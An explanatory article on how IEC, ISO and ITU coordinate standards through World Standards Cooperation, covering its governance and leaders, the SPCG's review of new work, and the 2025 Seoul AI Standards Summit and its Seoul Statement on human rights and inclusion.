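# World Standards Cooperation: how IEC, ISO and ITU coordinate on AI standards

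## How the three organizations divide and coordinate standards work

World Standards Cooperation (WSC) is the arrangement through which three international standards bodies coordinate their work: IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and ITU (the International Telecommunication Union). The three bodies, all with headquarters in Geneva, set it up in 2001. WSC publishes no standards itself. Its members are the senior officers of the three bodies, and at working level a separate group compares the bodies' plans for new fields of work. Since 2024 the three have also used WSC to run joint projects on artificial intelligence, including a summit and a public database of AI standards. (The World Semiconductor Council, an unrelated industry group, goes by the same initials.)

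The three organizations need to coordinate because some technologies fall within the scope of more than one of them. Software that manages traffic in a mobile phone network, for example, concerns the people who write standards for telecommunications, for AI, and sometimes for electrical equipment. If each group writes its own rules, a manufacturer may face contradictory requirements or pay to meet two standards that do the same job.

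### What an International Standard is

An International Standard is a voluntary technical document that experts from many countries develop by consensus in an international standards body. It may specify the format of a video file, a test for the strength of paper, or a way to check the quality of data used to train an AI model. Publication alone does not oblige anyone to follow it, and the publishing body cannot fine a company for ignoring it.

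Standards from the three organizations gain legal force only through contracts, laws or regulations. If a buyer writes a standard into a purchase contract, a supplier who departs from it is in breach. A government can cite a standard in a law or regulation, either as a requirement or as one accepted way to show that a product complies.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets no standards, but its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade "strongly encourages" member countries to base their measures on international standards. Alan Wolff, then a WTO deputy director-general, described the agreement that way to WSC's members in February 2018, in remarks attached to the minutes (World Standards Cooperation, 2018). Governments may still regulate for health, safety or the environment, provided their rules do not discriminate or create unnecessary obstacles to trade.

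Wolff illustrated the effect of diverging rules with a BMW he had bought in Switzerland and could not register in the United States. If he had instead brought one to Switzerland from BMW's South Carolina plant, a later Swiss buyer could not have registered it. Wolff thought divergence would be easier to avoid in AI and robotics because the standards bodies were starting from scratch. But he warned that competing standards could "build insurmountable walls" and lead to fragmented regulation later.

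### Three bodies with different members

IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. ITU covers telecommunications and radio, and its standardization sector, ITU-T, publishes standards called Recommendations. ISO covers most other subjects, including paper, steel, traditional medicine and the management of organizations. Information technology did not clearly belong to either ISO or IEC, so the two share a committee for it.

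| | IEC | ISO | ITU-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal character | Non-treaty organization | Non-treaty organization | Sector of a United Nations agency |
| Members | National committees | National standards bodies | States, joined by companies, universities and other organizations |
| Board or group that oversees technical work | Standardization Management Board (SMB) | Technical Management Board (TMB) | Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group (TSAG) |
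| Where AI standards are written | Joint subcommittee with ISO | Joint subcommittee with IEC | Study groups |

States themselves are members of ITU. In ISO and IEC, a national member represents each country, and that member need not be part of the government. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), for example, is a private non-profit organization. Under its *International Procedures* (2025), American interests take part in both bodies through ANSI's membership. ISO also has different grades of membership. It tells prospective members that subscribers may help to develop standards, correspondent members may also take part in policy and sell ISO's publications, and only full members govern the organization.

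Companies can join ITU-T directly. In May 2025 it had 266 Sector Members, 228 Associates and 178 academic members, according to its activity report for TSAG (ITU, 2025). An engineer at a network equipment company can work in ITU-T under the company's membership, but normally takes part in an ISO committee through a national member. As a result, no officer in WSC can commit the members of the other two bodies, and each has limited ability to commit the members of their own.

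### What WSC can and cannot decide

According to ITU's *World Standards Cooperation*, WSC is to strengthen the voluntary, consensus-based standards systems of its three founders, promote the adoption of their standards worldwide, and resolve "any outstanding issues" about cooperation in their technical work. ANSI also lists promoting conformity assessment (testing and certifying products against standards) among WSC's goals.

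Resolving outstanding issues is the only one of WSC's tasks that sounds like a power, and the minutes of its 2018, 2019 and 2020 meetings show little sign that WSC used it. The officers chose themes for World Standards Day, planned workshops with academics, discussed a white paper and reviewed a three-year plan of activities. None of the three agendas included a technical dispute between committees.

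The minutes also answer most of the practical questions about how WSC runs:

- The chair rotates. ITU held it in 2017, IEC in 2018, ISO in 2019 and ITU again in 2020.
- WSC has no standing secretariat in these records. The body that holds the chair also supplies the secretary from its own staff, so both jobs move every year.
- None of the agendas has a budget item. The officers assign each activity to one of the three bodies, which presumably pays for it.
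- The minutes contain no instruction to a technical committee.

WSC does not fully control its own rules. When the officers backed new terms of reference in February 2020, they noted that the relevant bodies of each organization would still have to approve them (World Standards Cooperation, 2020). ITU (2020) put a revised text before TSAG that September. The February minutes predate this revision, so some working details may have changed, but the basic design seems to have survived. A notice that ITU reissued in *Governance and expected deliverables of TSAG Representatives to the SPCG* (2025) defines WSC as the officers of the three organizations, whose job is to support cooperation at the "highest and strategic levels".

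This arrangement depends on goodwill, and an episode from 2018 shows the limits of that. IEC wanted a joint event for trade negotiators alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meetings that August, but expected to learn the exact date only two months ahead. ITU called that unacceptable and reserved the right to withdraw. WSC could only record that ITU would confirm later, and the following year IEC reported that the event had not taken place. At that 2019 meeting the chair also regretted that so few ITU colleagues had come. The head of ITU-T's secretariat had not attended in person for a second year, and the chair reminded participants that WSC's success depended on commitment from the top, according to World Standards Cooperation (2019). In 2020 the officers' list of lessons included a "sense of urgency" and the need for a more concrete agenda.

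WSC's public work has since grown. In a report to ITU-T's 2024 assembly, ITU (2024) listed standards events held alongside three G20 presidencies, statements on climate and on the Global Digital Compact (the UN's agreement on digital cooperation), and the new AI projects. That year, ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, described WSC's two areas of activity as technical collaboration and "promoting a positive message about standardization", as quoted in ITU's *AI Governance Day*. Most of the technical collaboration happens one level below WSC.

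### How the coordination group compares new work

The Standardization Programme Coordination Group (SPCG) has met since 2019. IEC's SMB, ISO's TMB and ITU-T's TSAG each send five representatives, and the three secretariats have permanent seats (SPCG, 2023). In early 2025, ITU-T's five representatives listed contact addresses at Apple, NEC, Ericsson, Orange and ZTE, which are fairly typical of the organizations that do ITU-T's work.

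The procedure comes from the SPCG's *Approved terms of reference*, and it begins when someone proposes a new field of technical activity in any of the three bodies:

1. Staff of the body that received the proposal tell the SPCG's chair and secretary, if the subject might interest another body.
2. All SPCG members receive the information and indicate whether they see a common interest that calls for coordination or joint work.
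3. If the members broadly agree that they do, the group writes a specific recommendation. All of this should take no more than two weeks.
4. The recommendation goes to SMB, TMB and TSAG, for information or action.
5. The relevant board makes the final decision on the proposal and informs the group.

The members of the body that received the proposal can keep reviewing or voting on it in the meantime, so a recommendation has to arrive quickly to be useful. The boards intended this, and wanted the group to work by email and video call, so that its work would not delay new standards.

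The SPCG can recommend a coordination group made up of committee leaders, a joint working group that drafts a shared standard, or a committee that spans two or more of the bodies. It can also suggest how to divide the work. ITU-T uses the word "recommendation" for its standards, but a footnote in the terms of reference specifies that the word has its dictionary meaning here, so the boards can reject what the SPCG recommends.

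For work already under way, the group first encourages the leaders of overlapping committees to talk informally, and recommends a formal coordination group only where that is not enough. Its principles allow some overlap if the bodies have planned it, and focus on avoiding conflicting requirements.

In the annual report that ITU (2025) passed to TSAG, the SPCG counted 79 proposals up to January 2025, 53 of which interested more than one body. It wrote 39 recommendations, of which the boards took up 22. The SPCG called this number low and explained that some proposals do not go ahead, while others are put on hold or absorbed into existing structures. This explanation is plausible, but the totals do not separate those cases from recommendations that a board turned down.

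Eleven of the 79 proposals were new since the previous report. Their subjects included express delivery, digital marketing, Ayurveda and yoga, and cannabis facilities. Two concerned AI, and both came from ITU-T.

- For "artificial intelligence native for telecommunication networks", the SPCG pointed ITU-T to two subcommittees that ISO and IEC share, one on AI and one on telecommunications between systems.
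- For AI watermarking and multimedia authenticity, it found relevant work in both ISO and IEC, and noted that the bodies had set up a collaboration with outside organizations.

ISO and IEC publish a lot on AI but had no AI entries, probably because the SPCG screens new fields. They already have a subcommittee on AI, so a new standard it takes on would not normally count as a new field and trigger the procedure. The organizations use lighter tools to coordinate individual standards. Proposers have a checklist that includes looking for related work in the other bodies and contacting its leaders. The secretariats also circulate lists of new projects, such as the one ISO (2026) sent out in February 2026 with entries from all three organizations.

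The SPCG has also mapped fields of common interest, identifying more than 70 by mid-2023. It chose AI and machine learning as the pilot for a more detailed map that covers individual standards. In 2025 it was turning its tables into an interactive tool for WSC's website.

The boards acted on an SPCG recommendation in a case outside AI. In January 2026, SMB and TMB created a joint ISO and IEC committee on digital product passports, which are electronic records of what a product contains and where it came from. In the resolution, which appears in the Japanese Standards Association's *2026年 TMB 決議 （1- 32）* (2026), a bilingual collection of TMB decisions, the boards stressed the need for links with ITU-T study groups "as recommended by the SPCG". They told the new committee to report on those links in June and confirmed that IEC would keep the electrotechnical side of the subject. ITU-T got a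 liaison with the committee but not a share in it.

### Where AI standards are written

ISO and IEC write their general AI standards in a subcommittee called JTC 1/SC 42. Its parent, Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), is the two bodies' shared committee for information technology. JTC 1 has published more than 3,600 standards, according to *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Many of them, such as the MPEG-4 video format, are used in everyday products. SC 42's experts also help other groups. In May 2026, JTC 1 assigned the subject of resource-efficient software to another subcommittee, which plans to write a technical report with people from SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

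ITU-T has no single equivalent, and its study groups each handle AI within their own subject. A joint coordination activity on AI, which first met in March 2023, tries to keep an overview. Study Group 13, for instance, oversees a temporary group on networks with AI built in from the start. The same subject appeared in the SPCG's report, so an ITU-T project of this kind can be related to work in both SC 42 and other ITU-T study groups.

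ITU and JTC 1 sometimes develop a single text that both publish, under common procedures for cooperation known in ITU-T as Recommendation A.23. ITU-T's security study group and a JTC 1 subcommittee are currently developing a framework for age assurance systems this way, according to ITU's *Agenda, document allocation and work plan (Geneva, 26-30 January 2026)* (2026). Mujica's favourite example is the older high-efficiency video coding standard. In both cases the committees chose to share a text, which WSC cannot order them to do.

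Within the committees, members propose projects, supply the people who lead them, and nominate committee chairs. China is the clearest recent example in AI. At a press conference on 24 November 2026, Sun Wei of the State Administration for Market Regulation said that China had taken the lead in developing 29 foundational international standards on AI, in areas such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness. It was also coordinating work, through 15 technical organizations, on 49 international standards for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. Fu (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (roughly, "China leads development of 29 foundational international AI standards"), described this as a move from active participation to leadership.

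The count of 78 projects comes from the Chinese regulator. Whoever leads a project strongly influences the first draft and what the group discusses, but the other members still have to accept the result, so China does not control these 78 standards. Leading that many projects still gives China influence over many first drafts, and nothing in WSC's structure limits how many projects one country may lead.

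At the same event, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that "relevant" European Union bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules. China led the development of this 2024 standard on data quality for AI. Fan did not name the bodies, and a technical reference is weaker than a legal requirement, but adoption as a reference is usually how a voluntary standard begins to affect companies that had no part in writing it.

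### A joint project on authentic media

The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration is the best example so far of WSC's members working together on one AI problem. It grew out of a workshop on deepfakes and watermarking that ITU held on 31 May 2024, during its AI for Good summit in Geneva. According to ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, participants decided at the workshop to set up a collaboration that ITU would convene under WSC. The collaboration has met monthly since September 2024.

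Viewers need a way to tell where a picture, video or recording came from. One approach is to attach provenance data, a record of the source and later edits, which ITU compares to a nutrition label on food. Another is to embed a watermark. Several organizations had already written specifications for parts of this problem, but the data one company's camera attaches is of little use if another company's website cannot read it.

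Besides its three founders, the group's first participants were the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and the committee behind the JPEG image format. By May 2025, ITU's list of participants also included Adobe, Shutterstock, the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia AI, the Fraunhofer Institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and WITNESS, a human rights organization that works with video. Alessandra Sala of Shutterstock chairs the group. Its tasks are to provide a forum, map existing standards, find gaps, and help governments that are writing rules on the subject.

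In July 2025 the group released two papers, which ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* presented among that year's summit announcements. The technical paper is a survey. For each standard it gives a short description and a link, and it also charts which types of media the standards support. In the paper's summary, World Standards Cooperation (2025) sorted the standards into five clusters:

- content provenance
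- trust and authenticity
- asset identifiers
- rights declarations
- watermarking

ITU counted over 35 standards in six categories, while the paper has five categories. *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity through International Standards*, the other paper, is a policy paper for governments and regulators.

In a later article, *Building trust in AI-generated media*, Sala announced an updated technical paper and a new policy paper that compares how governments in different regions are responding to generative AI. The group has also started a student research programme on questions such as how platforms should communicate authenticity to users. Sala argues that neither detection tools nor regulation can solve the problem alone, and wants media literacy written into laws on deepfakes.

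All four papers describe or compare what others have written, and none is a standard. The survey can save developers a lot of time in finding out which watermarking specifications exist. If it reveals a gap, someone still has to propose a project in SC 42, an ITU-T study group or another standards body, and persuade its members to agree.

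## Who leads the cooperation

Senior officers of IEC, ISO and ITU lead WSC alongside their main jobs, and WSC has no president or chief executive of its own. The officers are chosen for those main jobs in different ways.

The members of ISO and IEC each elect a president, and a secretary-general runs each organization's staff in Geneva. Presidents tend to come from national standards bodies or industry. ISO's president, Khaled Soufi, also chairs the Egyptian Organization for Standardization, and IEC's president, James E. Matthews III, worked for more than 42 years at Corning, the American glassmaker. Secretaries-general can stay much longer than presidents. Sergio Mujica, a lawyer who had worked for Chile's government and the World Customs Organization, has run ISO's secretariat since 2017, and Soufi is at least the fourth president to work with him.

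ITU's member states elect five officials every four years: the Secretary-General, a deputy, and the directors of the bureaus for radio, standardization and development. Seizo Onoe, the director of the standardization bureau (TSB), runs a secretariat much as Mujica does, but member states elected him.

| Post | Holder in 2024–2025 | Holder in December 2026 | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO President | Sung Hwan Cho | Khaled Soufi | 2026–2028 |
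| ISO Secretary-General | Sergio Mujica | Sergio Mujica | Since 2017, now in a second five-year term |
| IEC President | Jo Cops | James E. Matthews III (handover unconfirmed) | 2026–2028 |
| IEC Secretary-General | Philippe Metzger | Philippe Metzger (unconfirmed) | Not known |
| ITU Secretary-General | Doreen Bogdan-Martin | Doreen Bogdan-Martin | 2023–2026, then 2027–2030 |
| TSB Director | Seizo Onoe | Seizo Onoe | 2023–2026, then 2027–2030 |

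The ISO entries are well supported. Cho ceremonially handed over to Soufi at the general assembly in Kigali in October 2025 (ISO, 2025). ISO's mid-2026 list of officers includes both Soufi and Mujica, and the Egyptian Organization for Standardization's *News Updates* reported that both attended an ISO Council meeting in Singapore. Mujica's two terms, counted from 2017, should end in 2027, and ISO's list names no successor. Javier García's current term as vice-president for technical management ends in December 2026. This matters to WSC because García chairs ISO's technical board, TMB, and his predecessors attended WSC's meetings.

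The evidence for IEC is older. According to ANSI's *U.S. Standards Leader James E. Matthews III Named IEC President-Elect* (2024), IEC members elected Matthews in Edinburgh in October 2024 to succeed Cops in 2026. A record of a 2024 IEC board meeting lists Metzger as Secretary-General and CEO. Neither source can confirm who holds these posts now, but there is no sign of a successor to Metzger or of a change to Matthews's schedule, so the table keeps both names with a warning.

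Both of IEC's recent presidents had held other posts there first. Jo Cops had been treasurer since 2018, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Belgian Jo Cops elected President of the IEC*. Matthews had chaired the Standardization Management Board (SMB), IEC's technical board.

### Who represents ITU, and who takes the chair

The Secretary-General heads all of ITU, but the TSB Director represents it in WSC. The minutes for 2018 and 2019 list the TSB Director, his deputy, the chair of TSAG and people from the radio bureau among ITU's participants and absentees, but not the Secretary-General. Metzger, Mujica and Onoe appeared together as WSC's leaders on a panel in May 2024. ITU's project officer for WSC also works in TSB, according to a speaker's biography in ITU's *International Standards*. This evidence shows a consistent practice over six years, but not a formal rule.

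When ISO or IEC holds WSC's rotating chair, that organization's president presides. James Shannon of IEC presided in 2018 (World Standards Cooperation, 2018) and John Walter of ISO in 2019 (World Standards Cooperation, 2019). Much of the follow-up goes to the heads of the secretariats. In 2018, for example, the meeting asked "the three CEOs" to develop an activity to promote trade and to find a way to collect themes for World Standards Day.

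If the three-year rotation has continued since 2020, ITU leads WSC in 2026 and IEC in 2027, probably under Onoe and then Matthews. This is an extrapolation, and the rotation may have changed, since WSC revised its terms of reference after those meetings. Its meeting schedule has also changed. WSC used to meet in February, but in 2024 it met in November.

### The November 2026 elections in Doha

ITU's member states re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as secretary-general at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the organization's highest decision-making body, which met in Doha, Qatar, from 9 to 27 November 2026. She ran unopposed (Telecompaper, *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*) and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham (*ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). In 2022 she beat Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25 (Capacity,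 *ITU elects American as new secretary-general by 139-25*, 2022).

Onoe was also the only candidate for his post. States re-elected him on 13 November for a term from January 2027 to December 2030, according to 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026) (roughly, "Seizo Onoe re-elected director of ITU's standardization bureau, second term to the end of 2030"). Neither ITU nor Japan's communications ministry gave his vote count when announcing the result. In 2022 he won with 93 votes, according to ITU's *选举* ("Elections"). Directors can serve only two terms, so ITU will need a new one in 2031.

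Onoe is an engineer and a former chief technology officer of the mobile operator NTT Docomo. Japan announced in June 2025 that it would nominate him again and lobby other governments for him. After the vote, Japan's communications minister described TSB as an important body for international rule-making and standardization in 6G, AI and quantum technology. That description helps explain why a government campaigns for the job, though it overstates what a secretariat can do with voluntary standards.

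Fiona Alexander, a former US official who worked on internet policy, thought the results left democracies in control of ITU's leadership. That is slightly overstated, because the new Deputy Secretary-General, Adel Darwish, comes from Bahrain, which is not a democracy. Alexander (2026) also noted in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that China won seats on ITU's Council and Radio Regulations Board, while Russia won none. The Council runs ITU between conferences and controls its budget, so its members have more say over funding for standards work than any WSC officer.

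### What the conference decided on AI standards

The states at the Doha conference agreed that ITU should promote the secure and interoperable use of AI and support the development of international AI standards. They also want it to help developing countries build AI skills. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists these among the conference's priorities, along with AI-enabled smart cities.

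The decision continues the approach of Resolution 101 on AI, which ITU-T's members adopted at their 2024 assembly in New Delhi. In a report to TSAG, ITU said the resolution emphasizes its "recognized role in establishing trusted AI standards". The published summary from Doha links the standards to "more efficient, resilient" information and communication technologies. This suggests that ITU's AI work stays close to networks and digital infrastructure, which leaves room for the general AI standards that ISO and IEC write in SC 42.

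The exact wording could change this picture. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the conference's Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. ITU posted a provisional text on 27 November but restricted it to authorized users, so outsiders cannot tell whether the states gave ITU new tasks on AI standards or mostly endorsed what it already does. ITU's strategic and financial plans for the four years from 2028 were also on the conference's agenda, and any new money for AI standards would have to fit within them.

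The text applies only to ITU, whatever it contains. ISO and IEC answer to their own members, so a vote by states in Doha does not add a project to SC 42's programme.

### What the officers have said and done about AI

The May 2024 panel, held during ITU's AI for Good summit week, is a good guide to how the officers see their job. Digital Watch's *Harmonizing High-Tech* (2024) has an automatic transcript. Mujica argued that governments and companies are confused about which AI standards to use, and that most users do not care whose logo is on the document. He said the bodies sometimes only need to exchange information, and in other cases can make their standards work together or recognize each other's. The most ambitious option he described is a single standard with all three logos.

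Mujica also thought agreed definitions from ISO and IEC would be a huge contribution, because people use words such as "risk" and "advanced AI" to mean different things. He singled out their AI management standard as well, which was published in late 2023 and covers how an organization assigns responsibility for AI and handles its risks.

Metzger went through SC 42's work on bias, explainability, human oversight, data quality and energy use. He gave automatic doors as an example of functional safety, because people need to know that a door will stay open when it should, including when AI controls it. IEC runs systems for certifying electrical products, and its certificates depend on repeatable tests, but Metzger said he could not yet offer a solution for assessing products that use AI.

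Onoe's examples came mostly from telecommunications. He said ITU had published over 100 AI standards and was working on about 120 more, in areas such as running networks, coding video and saving energy in data centres. This work is very different from the work on Metzger's list, so the totals are a poor measure of ITU's share in rules for trustworthy AI.

At the end, the moderator, Bilel Jamoussi, asked whether policymakers could rely on WSC to coordinate AI standards. The answer was "Of course", though anyone on the stage would probably have said yes.

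The officers can decide, without a vote of the bodies' members, what the three bodies jointly tell the outside world. In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which called for an exchange to help standards organizations work together more closely on AI. The SPCG drafted a reply that highlighted the three bodies' existing collaboration, and left WSC to decide whether to send it. The subject was on WSC's agenda on 28 November 2024, according to the SPCG's annual report, which ITU passed to TSAG.

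They can also draw attention to a subject and bring people together. ITU reported that leaders of all three bodies spoke about AI for World Standards Day in October 2024, during ITU-T's assembly in New Delhi. They have since publicly supported the AI summits and the standards database and provided staff for them. TSB's management also meets technology executives, and 20 of them came to a meeting in Dubai in December 2024 to discuss industry's priorities.

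### What they cannot order

None of these officers can start a standard on their own authority, or make a national member vote for or adopt one. Mujica said on the panel, "We do not create solutions looking for problems." Members tell ISO what they need, and the secretariat helps them develop it. He said he could hire two or three experts and have a new standard in two weeks, but it would lack the consensus and broad participation that ISO's process requires.

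The same applies at ITU, despite its status as a UN agency. Onoe cannot make the leaders of study groups attend their meetings. His report to TSAG in May 2025 listed 21 absences by vice-chairs from meetings since the previous July. Under ITU's rules, he can respond by raising the matter with the members concerned, "in an attempt to encourage" them to take part.

### The chairs of the coordination group

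The SPCG elects its own chair. Amanda Richardson was chair from 2019 to 2022, and Christian Gabriel followed in 2023, according to an SPCG presentation. ITU's *Report on SPCG’s activities* (2022) also lists Richardson as chair, with Martin Euchner of ITU as secretary.

The presentation gave Gabriel's term as 2023–2024, but he seems to have left early. When the group met in Paris on 18 November 2024, Thomas Korssell of IEC was already chair. The members re-elected him and the secretary, Mikaela Sampson of ISO, for two more years.

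Korssell is the most recent chair on record, but his second term was due to end in late 2026, so the group has either just changed chairs or is about to. He cannot continue, because a chair may serve only one extra consecutive term. Under the SPCG's terms of reference, the next chair has to come from ISO or ITU-T. The secretary should come from a different body than the chair, so if ISO supplies the new chair, Sampson's post would have to move to another body.

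## The International AI Standards Summit and the Seoul Statement

WSC's two main AI projects, the summit and the standards database, respond to a request from governments. In paragraph 58 of the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, UN member states call on standards bodies to collaborate on interoperable AI standards that "uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights", according to ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. The next two paragraphs concern standards bodies less directly. In paragraph 59, the states themselves promise to promote AI systems that respect linguistic and cultural diversity. In paragraph 60, they encourage partnerships, which standards bodies can also join, to train people in AI and widen access to models, data and computing power.

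Paragraph 58 sets no deadline and provides no funding. However, the states agreed to review the whole Compact at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and that review may cover what came of the request.

On 14 October 2024, World Standards Day, IEC, ISO and ITU announced a summit in Seoul for December 2025. In their joint announcement, which The Auditor (2024) reprinted, they presented the summit as a way to advance the Compact and respond to the UN advisory body's report on AI. Philippe Metzger of IEC expected it to bring "tangible, and concrete outcomes".

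### New Delhi came first

The three bodies made their announcement in New Delhi at the Global Standards Symposium, which ITU holds just before ITU-T's assembly every four years. A smaller AI standards summit was already taking place there that week. Onoe called it the "first edition" in *Help us ensure that AI standards create a better world* (2024) and said a second would follow in 2025. He also mentioned the AI standards database that the three bodies were starting to build.

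Others count Seoul as the first summit. techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, reported on the "first International AI Standards Summit", and Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* called the event "inaugural". The official count includes New Delhi. According to ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), a report to its members, ITU organized the 2024 summit in partnership with ISO and IEC, while all three organized the 2025 summit together. That makes Seoul the second summit, but the first standalone one. There seems to be little public record of the New Delhi meeting apart from the announcement of the Seoul summit.

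### Two days in Seoul

The Korean Agency for Technology and Standards (KATS), South Korea's national standards body, hosted the summit on 2 and 3 December 2025. Most reports put attendance at more than 300 people from 65 countries. The organizers gave that figure in ISO's press release *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), issued at nine o'clock on the first morning, which described who "will convene". In January 2026, ITU told its members that about 270 people from 49 countries had taken part. The later figure is probably right, since by then the organizers could count who had come.

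People needed an invitation to attend the summit, according to *International AI Standards Summit 2025*, an event notice from the civil society project CADE. The organizers did not explain in their announcements how they chose the guests.

South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, opened the summit. The Council of Europe reported that its deputy secretary general, Bjørn Berge, then spoke on a panel with the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, and senior officials from the World Bank, the World Trade Organization and the Digital Cooperation Organization. Later sessions covered AI governance, testing and certification, cybersecurity, and training for emerging economies. Participants also discussed particular sectors, including farming, finance and energy.

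The fullest account of the summit is the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *AI in the Service of Society Through International Standards*, by its acting director, Tatjana Bojanić. Wael William Diab, who chairs SC 42, explained that some of its AI standards give guidance while others can serve as a basis for certification. Representatives of TÜV, the German testing and certification group, argued that testers must consider where people will use an AI system. Esther Kunda of Rwanda's ICT ministry wanted developing countries to introduce AI sector by sector, especially in farming.

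Bojanić also reported that ITU's deputy secretary-general, Tomas Lamanauskas, said ITU had published about 70 AI standards and had more than 200 in development. In May 2024, Onoe had said ITU had published over 100. ITU is unlikely to have withdrawn 30 since then, so the two officials were presumably counting different things.

### What the four commitments ask for

IEC, ISO and ITU issued the Seoul Statement on the first morning of the summit. Their staff had discussed its subjects during the autumn, so participants received a finished text and did not negotiate it.

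The one-page statement contains four commitments, each with a sentence or two of explanation. None has a deadline or a measure of success. The three organizations make the commitments jointly, and the text assigns no task to SC 42, an ITU-T study group or any particular officer. It therefore leaves partly open to interpretation what a committee would have to do differently.

IEC, ISO and ITU promise to "actively incorporate" socio-technical dimensions in standards development, because the effects of AI depend on where people use it and how it interacts with them. For example, a committee writing a standard for testing software that ranks job applicants might normally specify how to measure the error rate. It would now also need to consider whether recruiters can overrule the ranking and what happens to people the software wrongly rejects. SC 42 already works on bias and human oversight, so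 this would extend its existing work. It would be a bigger change for a committee that writes network protocols. The Seoul Statement sets no minimum for what a standard must contain, so it is almost impossible to show that a committee has fallen short.

In the Seoul Statement, the three bodies promise to "deepen the understanding" of how standards and human rights affect each other, and add that AI standards "should be developed considering human rights throughout the AI lifecycle". Bojanić described this as a commitment to embed human rights throughout the life cycle, which goes further than the text.

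A committee that took the commitment seriously would ask early whether a proposed standard could, for example, affect people's privacy or equal treatment, and would consult an expert if so. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has designed such a procedure. According to ITU's *Human rights in standards development organizations and other relevant organizations* (2025), a comparative study by its secretariat, participants would ask the question when they approve a project, when the draft is mature, and before publication. The Seoul Statement doesn't require this step, so an organization could arguably meet the commitment by holding seminars.

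An **inclusive multistakeholder community** is one in which companies, governments, researchers and civil society groups all take part. To strengthen it, a committee would have to find the missing groups, make it practical for them to attend, and perhaps help with their costs. But the explanation already describes standards processes as "inclusive, collaborative, and consensus-based", so it is unclear what the three bodies think they need to change.

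The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have a firmer arrangement, in which four organizations representing trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses take part directly in technical work. The four organizations receive EU funding and have a formal right to give an opinion on drafts. The Seoul Statement offers no funding or comparable right, and sets no target for participation.

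**Public-private capacity building.** The three bodies promise more collaboration between governments and companies on AI training programmes that draw on international standards. Most of this work would fall to secretariats and national members, but a committee could help by writing guides and worked examples for small companies and regulators. This commitment is the closest to paragraph 60 of the Compact. It would also be the easiest to measure, by counting courses or the people who complete them, but the text includes no such number and no budget.

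Nothing in the statement corresponds to paragraph 59, on linguistic diversity.

### The case for the statement

The best argument for the statement is probably that standards already affect human rights, whether or not the engineers who write them discuss the subject. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, made this argument in Seoul. In an article after the summit, GNI (2025) cited the risks of weak encryption, biometric standards without safeguards against bias, and interception standards that make surveillance easier. Once a law refers to a standard, technical choices like these can work as regulation. GNI also criticized AI standards that defer to "applicable legal requirements", because the law protects people much better in some countries than in others.

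If GNI is right, the joint text is useful even without deadlines, because a delegate who raises human rights in a committee can now point out that all three organizations have accepted the subject as part of their work. GNI called the statement "an important first step" and wanted concrete standards to follow.

The Council of Europe, which oversees human rights treaties among its member states, also supports the statement. In his speech in *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, Berge proposed that law supply the principles and standards bodies supply the operational detail. The Council's convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject. The Council has also developed HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks that an AI system poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA is meant to help lawyers and engineers understand each other, for instance by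 translating the right to privacy into encryption requirements.

Berge called the Seoul Statement "an excellent summary of how to achieve responsible AI", but added that preventing misuse also takes regulation and education. He was not a neutral reviewer, since he used the speech to encourage more states to ratify the Council's treaty. Dividing the work between standards, regulation and education still makes sense without the treaty, because a committee of engineers is poorly placed to decide what a right means.

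Some ISO and IEC officials went further than the statement's text. ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, said the bodies "must systematically include social and human rights considerations" in their work, according to ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices*. Vimal Mahendru, who chairs IEC's technical board, told Tech.eu that connecting standards with human rights was a "necessary decisive step". Metzger was more modest, telling ITPro that "standards don't solve everything."

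### Access, expertise and speed

A comparative study by ITU's secretariat found that many standards organizations are effectively "pay-to-play", because membership fees and travel costs favour large companies. Civil society groups can formally take part in ISO's work through liaison arrangements, but few do.

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and GNI heard similar complaints at a workshop in Geneva in July 2025. According to their report, *Private sector leadership in human rights-aligned standard-setting* (2025), participants thought the culture, complexity and cost of standards bodies shut out civil society, small companies and people from poorer countries. Several wanted public access to draft standards and meeting records. One participant from a standards body said it was not enough to tell people "we are open, come to us". Even taking part may not bring much influence, since a dominant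 technology company can undermine a standard by refusing to implement it.

The three bodies made the third Seoul commitment in response to this criticism, but they did so at an invitation-only event and attached no money to it. OHCHR's presentation *Technical standards and human rights* (July 2026) still described the Global South as "dramatically underrepresented" and listed the dominance of English among the obstacles.

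Standards bodies also have few people who know much about human rights, and OHCHR acknowledges that human rights specialists know equally little about standards. In September 2025 ITU (2025) sent a questionnaire to about 120 people who lead or support ITU-T's study groups and its advisory group, TSAG. Of the 55 who answered:

- 84% considered human rights at least moderately relevant to their group's work
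- 40% had little or no familiarity with human rights in standardization
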